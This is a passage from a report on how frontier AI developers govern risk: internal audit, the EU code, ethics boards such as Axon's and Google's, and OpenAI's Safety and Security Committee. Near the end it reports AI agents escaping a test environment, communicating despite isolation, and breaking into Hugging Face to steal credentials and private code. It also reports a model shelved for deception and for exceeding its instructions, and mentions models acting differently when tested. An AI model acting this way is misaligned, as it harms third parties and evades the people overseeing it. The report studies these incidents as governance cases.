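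Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the three lines model reduces risk. Researchers can't easily run randomised trials on how companies organise themselves, and companies set up the model differently. A study of Denmark's 500 largest companies found that those following first- and second-line practices more closely performed better financially, but a company can make more money without becoming safer for the public.

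More research supports internal audit. Some studies found that it strengthens a company's internal controls and helps prevent and detect fraud. In a survey of 37 chief audit executives at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of units without an audit. The fraud results are more convincing than this small survey of perceptions, but accountants have had decades to learn how to spot false invoices, and nobody has comparable experience of spotting misleading tests of AI models.

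### The case for internal audit

Schuett (2024) argues more fully for the third line in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*. A chief risk officer tells the board how large a risk is, and the head of internal audit tells it how far to trust that estimate. Judging by public information, no frontier developer seemed to have an internal audit unit when the paper came out.

Auditors could start with the company's own evaluations. Developers may fail to test for an important capability, or may test it in a laboratory setting that poorly reflects real use. The people who test a model during training are often the ones building it, and they want to finish it. Auditors could look at how the company chooses its tests and sit in on discussions of the results. With enough technical skill, they could also check whether a model behaves differently when it can tell it is being tested.

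Auditors could also check whether the company follows its own safety framework. In several frameworks, companies commit to pausing development or deployment if safeguards are too weak for the model's capabilities. A pause would be extremely expensive, so the people involved have a strong reason to decide that the safeguards are good enough. Schuett suggests that auditors attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to see whether compliance is more than a formality.

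Internal audit could also take staff concerns to the board, though this is a less usual role for it. For example, an engineer might believe that a model is dangerous while the head of the project threatens to fire anyone who says so. The engineer could complain to the audit unit, which is independent of management. Because the unit is still inside the company, the engineer would not have to send sensitive information to an outsider.

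Schuett also names three limits:

- **Friction.** Auditors take up the time of senior researchers and executives, and may delay a release. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and Schuett thinks an audit might have added weeks or months. The delay can be worth it for the company as well. Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration, although an audit of risk management would not necessarily have caught them.
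- **Capture.** Senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors who are independent on paper. Schuett therefore wants outside auditors and red teams as well.
- **Individual skill.** Few people know both AI and auditing. A company can train auditors in AI or AI specialists in auditing, and Schuett recommends some of each. They would still lack an established method, because nobody has written one for frontier models.

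Schuett thinks that these problems are reasons to design the unit carefully, and that the law will eventually have to require some outside check on developers, possibly including a duty to have internal audit. The capture problem seems the hardest of the three. A company can hire better auditors and give them more time, but the auditors are auditing the executives who make those decisions.

### Auditing one system from start to finish

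Some of the missing method already existed for narrower products. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), Raji, Smart and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, proposed a procedure that a company's employees could follow before launching a product. They illustrated it with an invented consultancy that has two clients. One wants software to screen reports of child abuse, and the other wants a photo booth that takes a picture when people smile.

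1. **Scoping.** The auditors review what the product is for and compare it with the company's stated principles. They write an ethical review and an assessment of the product's social impact, and involve independent experts and people from marginalised groups.
2. **Mapping.** They record who is building what, interview the engineers and start a list of possible failures, using a technique from aerospace called failure modes and effects analysis. A false alarm from the abuse software could break up a family, and a missed case could cost a child's life. The photo booth might fail people with autism or people from cultures where smiling in photographs is less usual.
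3. **Collecting documents.** With a checklist, the auditors gather records of the data and the model, and can require the product team to write any that are missing. The records for the smile detector show that about 78% of the faces in its data belong to people aged 45 or under.
4. **Testing.** The auditors try to make the system fail, starting with the failures that worry them most. They then rank each risk by likelihood and severity.
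5. **Reflection.** They compare the results with the company's principles, agree a plan of repairs with the engineers and write a final report. A separate file keeps the whole history, so that someone can later reconstruct the main decisions.

The photo booth could go ahead with more varied training data and a smile trigger that customers have to switch on. The company might delay or cancel the abuse software.

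This is a useful account of what an auditor might do day to day, and Raji and colleagues admit that the work is "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical". However, the audit they describe takes place inside a company and differs from the independent unit that Schuett has in mind. The findings go to company leadership and the product team, with no separate route to the board. Auditors also help write the repair plan, so they could later be checking their own work. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that internal auditors share the interests of the company they audit, and warn that an audit can turn into reputation management. They also leave open how well a system must perform to pass. A general-purpose model is also harder to scope, because it has no single intended use to review.

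### Setting up an audit unit

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, a December 2025 paper by Gomez, Buick and colleagues, covers the practical choices. They worked in a programme run by Arcadia Impact, a London organisation, and hoped to inform guidance on the EU code.

A company first has to decide what the unit will audit. In the hospital example, an audit of the model would check whether the attack test measured the model's real ability. An audit of the surrounding systems would check whether the company could notice a customer carrying out such an attack, or stop a thief from copying the model. An audit of governance would check whether the finding reached the person who approved the release. Gomez and colleagues expect model audits to give the most direct evidence of danger, but also to cost the most, go out of date fastest and interfere most with releases.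 Governance audits are cheaper and stay current longer, but can miss technical problems. The credit agency Equifax, for example, had risk registers and incident policies before its 2017 data breach, but still failed to fix a known flaw that attackers then used.

The company must then choose who does the work. Employees know its systems and can keep sensitive material inside the company. But outsiders may not trust them, and a safety researcher who moves into audit should wait before auditing any controls he or she helped design. An outside firm can start quickly and looks more independent, but it would need access to secrets that a developer may be unwilling to share. The firm may also want to sell the company other services. Gomez and colleagues favour a mixture for its flexibility, with a chief audit executive inside the company who brings in outside specialists. The arrangement can change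 over time. Monzo, a British online bank, outsourced all its internal audit in 2018 but had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

Companies normally audit their high-risk areas once a year. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models come out about every 110 days, so a yearly audit of model tests could be three releases behind. They suggest keeping annual audits for governance and stable systems, checking more often where risks change quickly, and automating monitoring where possible. Even a rapid review of an unexpected problem takes six to eight weeks, which would be too slow for the hospital finding unless the company postponed its launch.

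Access largely determines how much an audit is worth. The paper distinguishes four types of information:

| Information | Examples | What auditors can learn | Security risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts, board minutes | Who is supposed to decide | Low |
| Procedural | System documents, test methods | Whether the design of a control makes sense | Moderate |
| Operational | Interviews, incident records | Whether people follow the procedure | Medium to high |
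| Technical | Model weights, logs, test results | Whether the technical controls work | Highest |

The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. A company can reduce the risk of theft during an audit by limiting auditors to a secure room, a short period or a small part of the data. OpenAI similarly gave Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, limited access to the private reasoning of two models. If auditors cannot see enough, professional standards require them to say they offer only limited assurance. That phrase matters to directors because an audit based on charts and policies may look as thorough as one based on logs.

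Gomez and colleagues compare options using auditing standards and examples from other industries. They had no working audit unit at a frontier developer to study, so their ratings of cost and friction are informed guesses.

### How the EU code divides responsibility

The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the EU's code of practice uses the terms "ownership", "support and monitoring" and "assurance" for roughly the same jobs as the three lines, and adds "oversight" for the board or a similar body. Like Schuett's 2022 paper, it uses the phrase "cascading responsibility structure" for the way executives pass duties down to managers.

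In Schuett's version, the product teams assess the risks of their own work and the risk function checks those assessments. Under the code, the executive in charge of monitoring is also expected to conduct risk assessments. This executive would therefore depend less on what the product teams choose to reveal, but could end up monitoring his or her own assessment.

The code is also more flexible about internal audit. It calls for someone to give the board assurance, such as a head of internal audit, with support from "an internal audit function, or equivalent". A suitable sub-committee could take the role instead, but without its own staff it would struggle to trace findings through test logs. For small and medium-sized companies, periodic assessment by the board itself is enough.

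The code is stricter about resources than most earlier advice. It requires the board and top executives to check whether everyone with a risk role has enough staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power matters because risk staff who cannot rerun a test have little basis for disputing its result. The code also lists signs of a healthy risk culture, such as staff saying in anonymous surveys that they feel comfortable raising concerns.

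A company that does all of this is presumed to have met the code's requirement for clear responsibilities. It may instead divide the work in another way that suits its structure. In either case, its safety framework must describe who does what. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, shows how an imaginary developer might set out such a document, with a part on responsibilities, resources and culture.

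### What frontier developers have published

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with a published safety policy: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. A company can publish a policy without explaining who does what. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compared five of the twelve and three Chinese developers with the EU code. The table shows the position in November 2025, and some of the companies have since revised their policies.

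| Company | Who decides on a release | Who monitors or challenges | Audit | Who oversees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, then the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Responsible Scaling Officer | Security programme | Board and trust |
| OpenAI | Company leadership | Safety Advisory Group | Security controls | Board committee |
| Google DeepMind | Internal councils approve the response when a model reaches an alert threshold | AGI Safety Council | Mentioned only as an example of a safeguard | The same councils |
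| Meta | A leadership team, members not named | Unclear | None mentioned | The same leadership team |
| xAI | Not defined | Named risk owners, but no monitoring body | None mentioned | None named |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud | No framework found | No framework found | No framework found | No framework found |

Anthropic and OpenAI had published the clearest divisions of roles, but neither matched the three lines model. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer both helped make release decisions and monitored the policy behind them. OpenAI separated advice from approval more clearly, although company leaders did both. The audits in both frameworks concerned security. The comparison found no company with an internal audit unit that checked all of the company's risk management and reported to the board.

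*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar result for all twelve developers. It scored their frameworks against 65 criteria, drawn mostly from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score for having an executive risk officer was 0%, and only Anthropic documented a comparable position. Seven of the twelve scored 0% on internal audit.

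These scores measure only what companies published, and some may do more. Alphabet and Microsoft, for example, have company-wide internal audit units. Even so, Stelling and colleagues found more room for easy improvement in governance than in any other area. The median company scored 20% there, while a company that copied the best competitor's commitment on each point would have scored 75%. Developers could close that gap without a scientific breakthrough, which better ways of measuring risk might require.

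Some developers have published more since. In May 2026 OpenAI announced its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), which has a separate section on how responsibility for risk management is allocated. In July the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* gave Anthropic the highest overall grade, partly for its governance, while xAI fell from fourth place to seventh.

A published division of roles can also go out of date quickly. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI's Preparedness team compiled the report on GPT-5's safeguards, but the company dissolved the team in August 2026.

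## Ethics boards and review committees

Several technology companies set up ethics boards years before frontier developers published safety frameworks. An ethics board is a group that an organisation creates to promote ethical behaviour within it. Its members may be employees or outsiders, and they may spend more time on privacy or discrimination than on catastrophic risks.

In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) set out five questions for companies that want one, about the board's responsibilities, legal structure, members, decisions and resources. They wrote for companies that develop the most advanced AI, and judged each option by how much it would reduce serious harm to people. They recommend no single design, but five real boards give some idea of how the options work.

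| Board | What came to it | Members | Power | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council | Hard questions about AI, such as facial recognition | 8 outsiders | Advisory | Google ended it in April 2019, nine days after announcing it |
| Axon's AI Ethics Board | Police technology in development | 12 outsiders | Advisory | Nine members resigned in June 2022; Axon set up a different council |
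| Microsoft's Aether Committee | Sensitive uses of AI, later new technical questions | About 20 employees | Advisory | Continues to advise; a permanent office reviews the cases |
| DeepMind's Institutional Review Committee | Human rights policy, the AlphaFold release | Employees | Unclear from outside | By 2025 the company's safety framework relied on other internal councils |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Disputed posts on Facebook and Instagram | 22 outsiders in 2023 | Binding on individual posts | Still issuing rulings in 2025 |

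### Responsibilities

Schuett and colleagues list six jobs an ethics board could do. It could advise the company's directors, oversee the release of models and research, help assess risks, review the company's risk management as a whole, interpret its ethics principles, or hear from whistleblowers.

They consider releases one of the most important points at which to intervene. Besides judging individual models, a board could write a release strategy, such as the staged release OpenAI used for GPT-2. OpenAI published smaller versions first and waited to see whether anyone misused them.

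If an ethics board helps assess risks, other teams could become less careful because they expect the board to catch their mistakes. Having the board review the company's risk management would add little where internal auditors already do so. It could add a lot at companies without such auditors, although few ethics board members have an auditor's skills or time. A board could also interpret the company's principles. One of Google's, "be socially beneficial", is too vague to settle a case without interpretation. A board might decide, for instance, that releasing an easily misused model would violate it.

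Eric Horvitz, a senior researcher at Microsoft, and Brad Smith, the company's president, founded its Aether committee in 2016, and the committee's responsibilities later changed. Aether stands for "AI and ethics in engineering and research". In 2017 a working group proposed criteria for "sensitive" uses of AI, which would need a special review before deployment. A use is sensitive if it has a significant probability of causing serious physical or psychological injury, harming someone's legal position or chances in life (by affecting access to credit or housing, for example), or restricting human rights.

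Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action* describes how a facial recognition case was reviewed. An employee submitted three proposed uses through a central tool. A colleague, titled a Responsible AI Champ, then gathered the facts and looked for guidance from similar cases. If there was none, the case would go to Aether's working group. The hardest cases went on to the full committee, which took some to senior leaders with a set of options.

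According to *Aether Committee*, on Eric Horvitz's website, these reviews led Microsoft to decline some customers' projects and limit others. In 2019 Aether helped create an Office of Responsible AI, which took over the reviews and now oversees the company's internal rules. Aether went back to advising on new problems. Its experts studied early versions of GPT-4 and the programming assistant GitHub Copilot, and gave the product teams guidance months before general release. This division makes sense because people with other jobs can work out criteria for difficult cases, but a company needs dedicated staff once such cases arrive every week.

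### Legal structure

An ethics board can be part of the company or a separate legal entity that has a contract with it. Employees on an internal board know whom to ask and can hear about a project early. But the company's leaders can disband the board whenever they like, and members may damage their careers by opposing a launch.

DeepMind's internal Institutional Review Committee oversaw the company's human rights policy and, as Schuett and colleagues note, played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. That is a good sign that the committee had influence, since AlphaFold was among the company's most important projects, but outsiders cannot tell whether it could have blocked the release. The company later gave other councils a role in its safety framework, and it is not clear whether the older committee still exists under its original name.

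An external board is more independent than an internal one and can have legally enforceable powers. It could also work for several companies, which would spread the cost and give its members more experience. But it has to rely on public information and whatever the company shares. Schuett and colleagues expect few companies to accept an external board with real power, because it would be independent.

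Meta gave its Oversight Board more financial independence than most companies give such bodies. It pays money into a trust several years in advance, and the trust funds a company that contracts the board's members. Meta therefore can't easily punish members for an unwelcome ruling by withholding their pay. However, Meta appoints the trustees and would have to decide whether to add money when the funds ran out.

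### Members

Google's council failed because of its membership. *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019) named eight people in March 2019, including a philosopher, a former diplomat, the founder of a drone company and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. They were to meet four times that year and publish a summary of their discussions. MIT Technology Review's *Google appoints an AI council to head off controversy* (2019) reported that Google hoped the group would help it handle moral hazards "without press scandals, employee protests, or legal trouble".

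Employees protested within a week. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Google pulls plug on AI, tech advisory board*, privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti resigned on March 30, saying that the council was not the right place for him to do this work. On April 1, thousands of employees circulated a petition to remove James because of comments about transgender people and immigration. Google ended the council on April 4 and promised to find other ways to get outside opinions.

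Schuett and colleagues recommend that a separate committee, with enough time and expertise, choose the first members. The board should then choose new members itself, because a company that keeps control of appointments can gradually change the board's direction. Meta used a formation committee for its Oversight Board. Such a committee might have spared Google some trouble, but it would have faced much the same dilemma, because a council meant to represent a divided public will include people whom some employees find unacceptable, and leaving them out would bring complaints from the other side.

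Most of the boards that Schuett and colleagues looked at had between 10 and 20 members. Larger boards can take more cases and hold a wider range of views. Smaller boards can reach agreement more easily, but a single conflict of interest matters more. Most boards need technical, ethical and legal expertise. Management is more likely to listen to senior people, which is especially useful to a board that can only advise, but senior people are also harder to recruit. Members should be removable only for special reasons, such as breaking the board's code of conduct, and never because of what they decided.

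Time may be the hardest thing to get from good candidates. Axon's board met officially twice a year, with other contact in between. On that schedule, a board at a frontier developer would probably miss some releases altogether.

### Decisions, and whether they bind

Even routine procedural rules can stop a board from acting. If a board needs too many members present, or too large a majority, it may be unable to object to the company's plan, and the company will go ahead. If only the company can call an emergency meeting, the board may not meet when it most needs to.

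A contract can make an external board's decisions binding. Even then, as Schuett and colleagues point out, the company could break the contract and accept the legal liability. It could also keep the right to override decisions, perhaps on the condition that its directors reach the same majority as the ethics board. It is difficult or impossible to make an internal board's decisions legally binding.

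In 2023, Meta's Oversight Board was the only known ethics board that could make binding decisions. It can order Meta to restore or remove a post. This power is unusually easy for a company to give away, because obeying a ruling on one post costs very little and a mistake is easy to reverse, whereas blocking the release of a model could cost billions. The board's decisions on Meta's general policies are not binding, so Meta did not need its agreement to relax the rules on hateful speech in January 2025.

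An advisory board can still publish its advice, and its members can resign. Employees and shareholders may then put pressure on the company. The members of Axon's board tried most of these measures.

Axon makes Taser stun weapons and is the dominant US supplier of police body cameras. Its AI Ethics Board had some influence for about four years. In its first report, in 2019, the board concluded that face recognition was not reliable enough to justify using it on body cameras, and Axon agreed not to sell it for that purpose. The company also withdrew a tool that collected data from social media.

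In 2021 Axon told its ethics board that it wanted to put Tasers on drones, according to the Policing Project (2023), a group at New York University that staffed the board. The company proposed a small trial in which police would use a drone only where it might save an officer from having to fire a gun. In May 2022 the board voted 8–4 against the trial. Since Axon was free to ignore the vote, the members also worked out what controls a responsible trial would need.

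That month a gunman attacked a primary school in Uvalde, Texas. On June 2 Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a much bigger plan to station armed drones, linked to surveillance cameras, in schools and other public places to stop mass shootings. The board had never considered this use. Its chair, Barry Friedman, said in The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) that he had begged Smith to consult the board first, as its operating principles required. Nine members resigned four days after the announcement. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they wrote that they had "lost faith in Axon's ability to be a responsible partner".

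Axon then paused the project, so the members probably achieved more by leaving, which they could do only once, than they had by voting. A foundation later filed a shareholder proposal to end the drone work. In April 2023 Axon said it still saw opportunities for robots with "less-lethal" weapons, and in July it bought a Belgian drone maker.

### Resources

Axon paid each member of its ethics board $5,000 a year plus $5,000 per meeting, so someone who attended both official meetings received $15,000. Meta's Oversight Board had an annual budget of $20 million, and its part-time members reportedly earned six-figure salaries. But Axon's board had help from the Policing Project, which did research for it and drafted its reports. Without such help, part-time members must either do the administrative work themselves or rely on the company's staff.

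A company that pays a board directly can use the money to influence it, so Schuett and colleagues prefer indirect payment, such as through a trust like Meta's. They also think a board should be able to hire outside experts, although an audit the company would have commissioned anyway adds cost without much benefit.

Information is harder for a board to get than money. A company can withhold a document, send it late, or bury the important part in a long report. Schuett and colleagues suggest that board members compare what managers tell them with what they hear from trusted employees, internal auditors and outside reviewers. Axon's ethics board spent more than a year considering one use of armed drones before the chief executive announced a different one. The board needed early notice when a proposal changed and a right to delay the announcement until it had looked at the new version, neither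 of which a bigger research budget would have provided.

### Algorithm review boards in finance and health

In *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024) looked for review boards that were more ordinary and less prominent than Google's or Meta's. In the summer of 2023 they interviewed 17 people who worked with AI or data science, mainly in technical roles, at companies, public agencies, non-profits and universities. Eight described a committee that reviewed algorithms. Four of these committees were in health organisations, two in finance, one in technology and one in government.

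The two review bodies in finance were the most settled. Both reviewed every model and examined the riskier ones more closely. Model risk specialists served on them as part of their jobs, consulted data scientists when necessary, and approved models by consensus. They mostly worked from documents instead of holding meetings. One interviewee said that a low-risk model could get approval almost instantly, while a complicated one took two weeks to a month.

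The health committees varied more. Their members included clinicians, biostatisticians, lawyers and experts in privacy or ethics. One decided by majority vote, another required unanimity, a third left the decision to its co-chairs, and the fourth had no power to decide. Approval for a tool that worked with electronic health records could take more than a year, with several checkpoints that each took three to seven weeks. The technology and government committees could not block anything.

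Ten of the 17 interviewees said that a good fit with bodies or methods the organisation already had helps this kind of governance succeed. Banks, for example, could add AI to their existing checks on financial models. Six mentioned support from leaders, which tended to bring staff and funding. The most common problem, which 13 raised, was tension with profit. Seven said people saw governance as losing money because it slowed development. Interviewees also found it hard to hold anyone responsible where a committee could not stop a project. Most of the committees relied on volunteers, and one had trouble finishing reviews on time because its members put their main jobs first.

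Some scholars had suggested that organisations could use their existing research ethics boards, called institutional review boards in the US, which check that studies treat human subjects safely and fairly. None of the interviewees thought these boards were enough for AI. The boards cover research, so they never see most commercial products, and projects that only use data are often exempt. A hospital could therefore build software from old patient records without a full ethics review, then use it to decide which patients get attention first. The boards also have no system for monitoring a product in the years after release. One health organisation required approval from its research ethics board and a separate review by its algorithm committee.

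Hadley and colleagues conclude that algorithm review boards are among the more effective ways to govern AI inside an organisation. Their interviews are good evidence of how such boards work but weak evidence that the boards reduce harm. The researchers did not compare accidents or bad decisions at organisations with and without a board, and nearly all the interviewees struggled to define success. The study also cannot show how common the boards are, because the researchers chose people likely to be involved in responsible AI, partly through conferences and personal contacts, and 18 of the 35 people they approached did not take part. Technical staff may also have known little about what happened to a board's advice higher up in the organisation. Only three interviewees discussed using generative AI, which many more organisations have since adopted.

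The committees mostly measured activity, such as the number of reviews, approvals and overdue repairs. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) has the same limitation. It counts more than 450 reviews of sensitive uses between July 2025 and June 2026, or about nine a week, and over 30% of them concerned AI agents. The company also reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release, or about 48 a week. A committee of volunteers could not keep up with that many reviews, so the figures support Microsoft's decision to create a permanent office. But the number of reviews cannot show how often reviewers changed a product, or whether they spent enough time on the dangerous products.

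### Reputation and safety

Critics often accuse companies of "ethics washing", or using ethics to look responsible without changing what they do. Four of the people Hadley and colleagues interviewed raised a similar concern. Google's council is open to this charge because the company dropped it so quickly when it became an embarrassment. Ryan Calo, a law professor who resigned from Axon's board, told The Markup that commercial interests can easily override ethical advice because it is not legally binding, and that "law needs to be a backstop".

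The record is better than the strongest version of this charge implies. Microsoft turned down business after its reviews, although outsiders can check very little of this. The company disclosed in 2019 that it had refused to sell facial recognition to some customers on human rights grounds, but a spokesman would not name them, according to Claims Journal's *Microsoft Turned Down Facial-Recognition Sales on Human Rights Concerns* (2019). It is therefore hard to tell what part Aether played. Meta's board has a clearer effect, because Meta has to follow its rulings on posts even when the company disagrees.

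Axon's decision on face recognition is probably the best example of an advisory board changing a product. The company followed the board's public advice for six years. Even here, the board may deserve only some of the credit. Associated Press' *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested* notes that civil liberties groups were also pressing companies to stop selling the technology to police, and that Motorola Solutions, Axon's closest competitor, held back a similar feature.

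In December 2025, Axon began testing face recognition on the body cameras of about 50 police officers in Edmonton, Canada, using watch lists of about 7,000 people. Smith called this early-stage field research and said that the technology had become much more accurate. The old board had left room for face recognition if it became far more accurate and worked equally well across races and other groups, so the return to it does not by itself contradict the board's position. But Axon concedes that poor lighting, distance and camera angle can still reduce accuracy more for people with darker skin. Friedman wants the company to publish its evaluations.

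Concern for reputation can also help a board by giving the company a reason to follow public advice. Public resignations preceded Axon's pause on armed drones. This pressure only works if outsiders can find out what the board recommended. Axon's current Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, created in September 2022, looks weaker in this respect. When The Markup examined it a year later, an Axon executive led it, it advised on a limited number of products a year, and its website had no public reports or operating principles. Axon (2026) described the council as independent and as a key part of its process for responsible innovation, in an October press release for a body camera with 25 times the AI processing power of earlier models.

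## Boards, trusts and the power to stop a release

Axon's chief executive could ignore the ethics board's vote because the board had no legal right to stop him. OpenAI and Anthropic have given legal powers to bodies whose members are meant to put the public ahead of the company's profits. But such a body needs more than a legal right to stop a release.

Suppose a company wants to launch a model on Monday, and a committee of part-time directors can veto it. If the launch needs the committee's approval, it can't go ahead until the members agree. If the committee can only order a halt, the launch goes ahead unless they act, so management benefits from telling them late. Suppose the members receive 200 pages of test results on Friday evening. Without their own staff, they can't check much of this over a weekend and will probably rely on the summary.

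If the members refuse anyway, management may fight back, investors could threaten to withhold money, and employees could threaten to leave. If management can replace the committee, it may do so after the first veto. Members who own shares would also lose money if their decision lowered the share price. Before Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, reports suggested that the sale could value the company at more than $2 trillion (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). At that valuation, a 1% fall in the share price after a postponed launch would cost shareholders about $20 billion.

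### OpenAI's board in 2023

OpenAI started as a non-profit whose board could dismiss the chief executive. On November 17, 2023, the board dismissed Sam Altman for not being "consistently candid" with its members. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that employees revolted and investors put heavy pressure on the board. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him left.

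This is the best-known conflict between an AI company's board and its management, but it was not a dispute over a release. An independent review later found that the board dismissed Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety. Testimony in the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI was broadly consistent with that finding. Ilya Sutskever, one of the directors who removed Altman, testified that he had been concerned about Altman's leadership for about a year beforehand, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Mira Murati, a former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had undermined her and did not always tell the truth.

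Candour matters to safety because a board that cannot rely on the chief executive's account of a model has little basis for vetoing its release. Elon Musk's lawyer alleged that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it did not need one. Piedmont Exedra, a Californian news site, reports that an expert witness on non-profit governance thought no board could accept such conduct. The witness was responding to a hypothetical and did not judge whether Altman had acted this way.

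The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman but could not make the dismissal last, because the company could not easily carry on without its employees and investors. A veto over a single model might be easier to defend, since employees have less reason to revolt over a month's delay than over the removal of their leader. But their financial interest in releases may have grown since 2023. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, told KPBS (2025) that non-profit status had made it hard for OpenAI to raise capital and pay its employees in equity, a problem that its later restructuring should ease.

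### The committee that can halt a release

OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. At first Altman was a member and the committee could only make recommendations. That September he left it, and the committee gained the power to supervise safety evaluations and delay launches, according to Fortune (2024). Its chair is Zico Kolter, who then headed Carnegie Mellon University's machine learning department.

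The Safety Advisory Group still makes recommendations to management, and the chief executive or a delegate decides on the release. The committee oversees major releases and can delay one until the company has dealt with its safety concerns, as OpenAI (2025) explained in an update for the Paris AI summit.

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public mission written into its charter. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept 26% of the shares and the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. California's attorney general, who supervises charitable assets in the state, could have objected. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out what OpenAI agreed to in return for the attorney general not objecting.

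Under the memorandum, the committee belongs to the non-profit. It can order safeguards, including a halt to a release, even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds. This power is valuable because thresholds cover only the dangers that someone anticipated. The two organisations must also sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. Kolter may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and receives the same information as its directors. Bartlett thought the deal was meant to give the committee a "pretty active role".

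The scope of the approval right is unclear. The contract is not public, and Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not explained what it counts as a "safety and security" matter. The non-profit must notify the attorney general before materially changing the committee's authority, but the memorandum does not expressly require the attorney general's consent. A San Francisco court would hear any dispute over the memorandum.

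The overlap between the two boards is a more serious weakness. After the restructuring, every director of the non-profit except Kolter also sat on the company's board, so almost the same people were on both sides of the contract. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that in this position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Aprill still considered the settlement stronger than earlier proposals, under which the non-profit would mainly have handed out grants.

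OpenAI has taken some steps to reduce the overlap. The memorandum required that, within a year, a second director serve only on the non-profit's board. Delaware's attorney general obtained a similar term, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). In September 2026, about a month before the deadline, the foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. Directors who sit on both boards must also take annual training on their separate duties from the company's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers.

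These steps probably help, but two directors can't outvote the rest of the board, and the memorandum does not protect Kolter from removal as chair. In a serious conflict, the committee's survival would depend largely on people who also run the company it was trying to stop.

Not For Private Gain puts the foundation's stake in OpenAI at close to $200 billion, so even a director with no personal shares oversees a charity whose wealth depends on the company's value. The company's directors must consider only the mission when they make safety decisions, which should also stop them from weighing the foundation's finances. Two directors who joined both boards in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are significant customers of OpenAI.

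The committee may also lack staff. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the non-profit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the non-profit a "grantmaking organization". The memorandum addresses this by requiring the company to provide, free of charge, the staff and resources that the non-profit reasonably needs. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the non-profit's board decides.

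### What the committee has delayed

There is public evidence that the committee has used its power. Kolter testified in May 2026 that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, without any pushback, and that its requests for more information before a final review had caused delays on many other occasions.

Kolter gave this account under oath, so it is better evidence than a company's description of its own procedures. But the account, as quoted in Not For Private Gain, omits the models' names, the length of the delays and the reasons for them. The lack of pushback could mean that management respects the committee, or that the delays were short and caused little disruption. The informal delays may be the more encouraging part, because they suggest that members ask for evidence before they approve a model.

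OpenAI made a more visible decision on September 28, 2026, when it announced that it would not go ahead with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Jackson (2026) reports in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that, in tests, the model was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions while pursuing a task.

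NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) attributes the delay to concerns that OpenAI's researchers had raised and does not credit the Safety and Security Committee. The committee may have been involved, or management may have acted without waiting for the committee to require it. A credible veto can lead a company to stop a release even if the committee never uses it, but outsiders cannot tell whether the company would have stopped anyway.

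A veto over releases also does not prevent harm that a model causes before release. In 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain reconstructs the events from OpenAI's disclosures and other reports. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, found a way to exchange messages. Around 700 of them took part in the attack, stealing internal credentials and copying private code.

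People at OpenAI had several chances to intervene. On June 27 the company's responders connected suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". On July 4 the agents crashed an internal server, and three days later OpenAI patched it and resumed its cyber evaluations. After the attack, the company took a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

The committee's mandate covers development as well as deployment, so it could have looked into these tests. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether anyone told the committee about the earlier problems. OpenAI has since given it oversight of the investigation. A rule specifying which incidents management must report within hours would probably help such a committee more than additional text about its right to halt a launch.

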